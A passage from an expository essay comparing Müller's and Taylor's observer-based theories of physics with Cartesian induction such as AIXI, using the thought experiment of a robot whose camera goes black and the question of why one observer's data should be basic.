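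This seems to threaten free choice, because an agent that knew in advance what the computer would do could do the opposite. Taylor answers that the agent can't find out in time. If the agent simulates the computer step by step up to a given moment, that moment has passed before the simulation reaches it. Someone could try to use a faster machine to announce the result beforehand, but the announcement would become part of the computer's input, so the machine would have to compute the announcement's effect before producing the announcement. Emmy is certain that she won't take the $10 bill, but she can refute that belief at any time by taking it. Taylor therefore denies that such beliefs can be laws. She doesn't claim to have proved that her account is consistent.

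Taylor's argument gives good reason to think that a physical theory needs some connection to an agent's observations and actions before anyone can check it. The argument doesn't show that the theory's simplicity should depend on the length of that connection. A physicist can judge a law by its equations and work out separately what a particular camera should record. Kosoy and Appel's agent does something similar when it searches a hypothesis about physics for its own program. An agent could therefore meet Taylor's demand without the privilege of vocabulary.

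### The black camera again

For a Cartesian agent, the idea that the laws of physics change when its camera goes black added 50 bits to a hypothesis, compared with 1,050 for a physical theory. Neither Müller nor Taylor seems to have answered this objection directly, but their theories have clear implications for it.

In the bit model, the robot's data might consist of its camera images, and *M* gives more weight to shorter programs that produce those data. The exception therefore takes as few extra bits to specify as it does for AIXI. AIXI's odds of $2^{50}$ to one were a questionable belief about a world with laws of its own, but in Müller's theory they would be the real odds, so a robot that feared a black image to that extent would not be mistaken.

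This answers the objection only for someone who already accepts the theory, and it brings back Kosoy's complaint that the robot and its engineers ought to agree. An engineer's data come through her own eyes, so an exception triggered by the robot's camera takes many more bits to describe, and her chance of experiencing the change is much smaller. Müller accepts that chances can differ between observers, and compares this to how lengths and durations differ in special relativity. But relativity has exact formulas for converting one observer's measurements into another's. Müller has a theorem that two observers' probabilities converge when their self states contain enough information, but no formula for the cases where they don't.

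On another universal machine the exception might take 5 bits or 500, and Müller counts a result as a prediction only if it holds on every machine. The theory therefore gives the robot no definite figure for what will follow its first black image. The same problem affects any prediction about a single next observation, including the one the dying patient wanted.

On Taylor's account, the robot can test the strange hypothesis by covering its lens. If nothing happens, it has refuted that version but not the versions with later triggers. Taylor's account has no prior, so it doesn't indicate which untested versions to take seriously, or whether the robot should risk covering the lens at all. Her argument about testing is compatible with adding a prior based on physical descriptions, which would make the strange versions very improbable, or one based on pixels, which would not.

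### Why this observer

Both theories also need to explain why an observer's states should be basic when physics doesn't single out any observer. Müller replies that no particular observer is special in his theory. Every possible self state exists as a mathematical pattern, and all follow the same law. He calls the result "maximally non-solipsistic", because it includes all possible minds.

This removes the favouritism towards one observer, much as UDASSA did by giving a weight to every observer's experience. It leaves the privilege of vocabulary in place, since the only law concerns strings of an observer's data and the physical world is an approximation derived from them. It also raises the question of what belongs in the string. Müller allows a self state to represent a brain, half a brain, a hard disc or the whole Earth, and argues that these all lead to nearly the same predictions in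 ordinary circumstances, but the predictions may differ in the unusual cases that motivate the theory. For example, if Charlie's self state covers only her brain, the rabbit leaves that state unchanged and she will probably never see the rabbit, whereas a self state that also covers her garden already includes it.

Taylor starts with the agent because observations are what physics has to explain. Scientists believe in physics because it accounts for the results of experiments, and an experiment requires somebody to act and to look. She argues that a theory that left out observers would undermine the grounds for accepting it. This explains why anyone with evidence must begin from their own, but it doesn't make that person's observations more fundamental than anyone else's. Taylor describes her account as nearly solipsistic so far, because it has only one agent and doesn't yet define what it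 would mean for there to be others.
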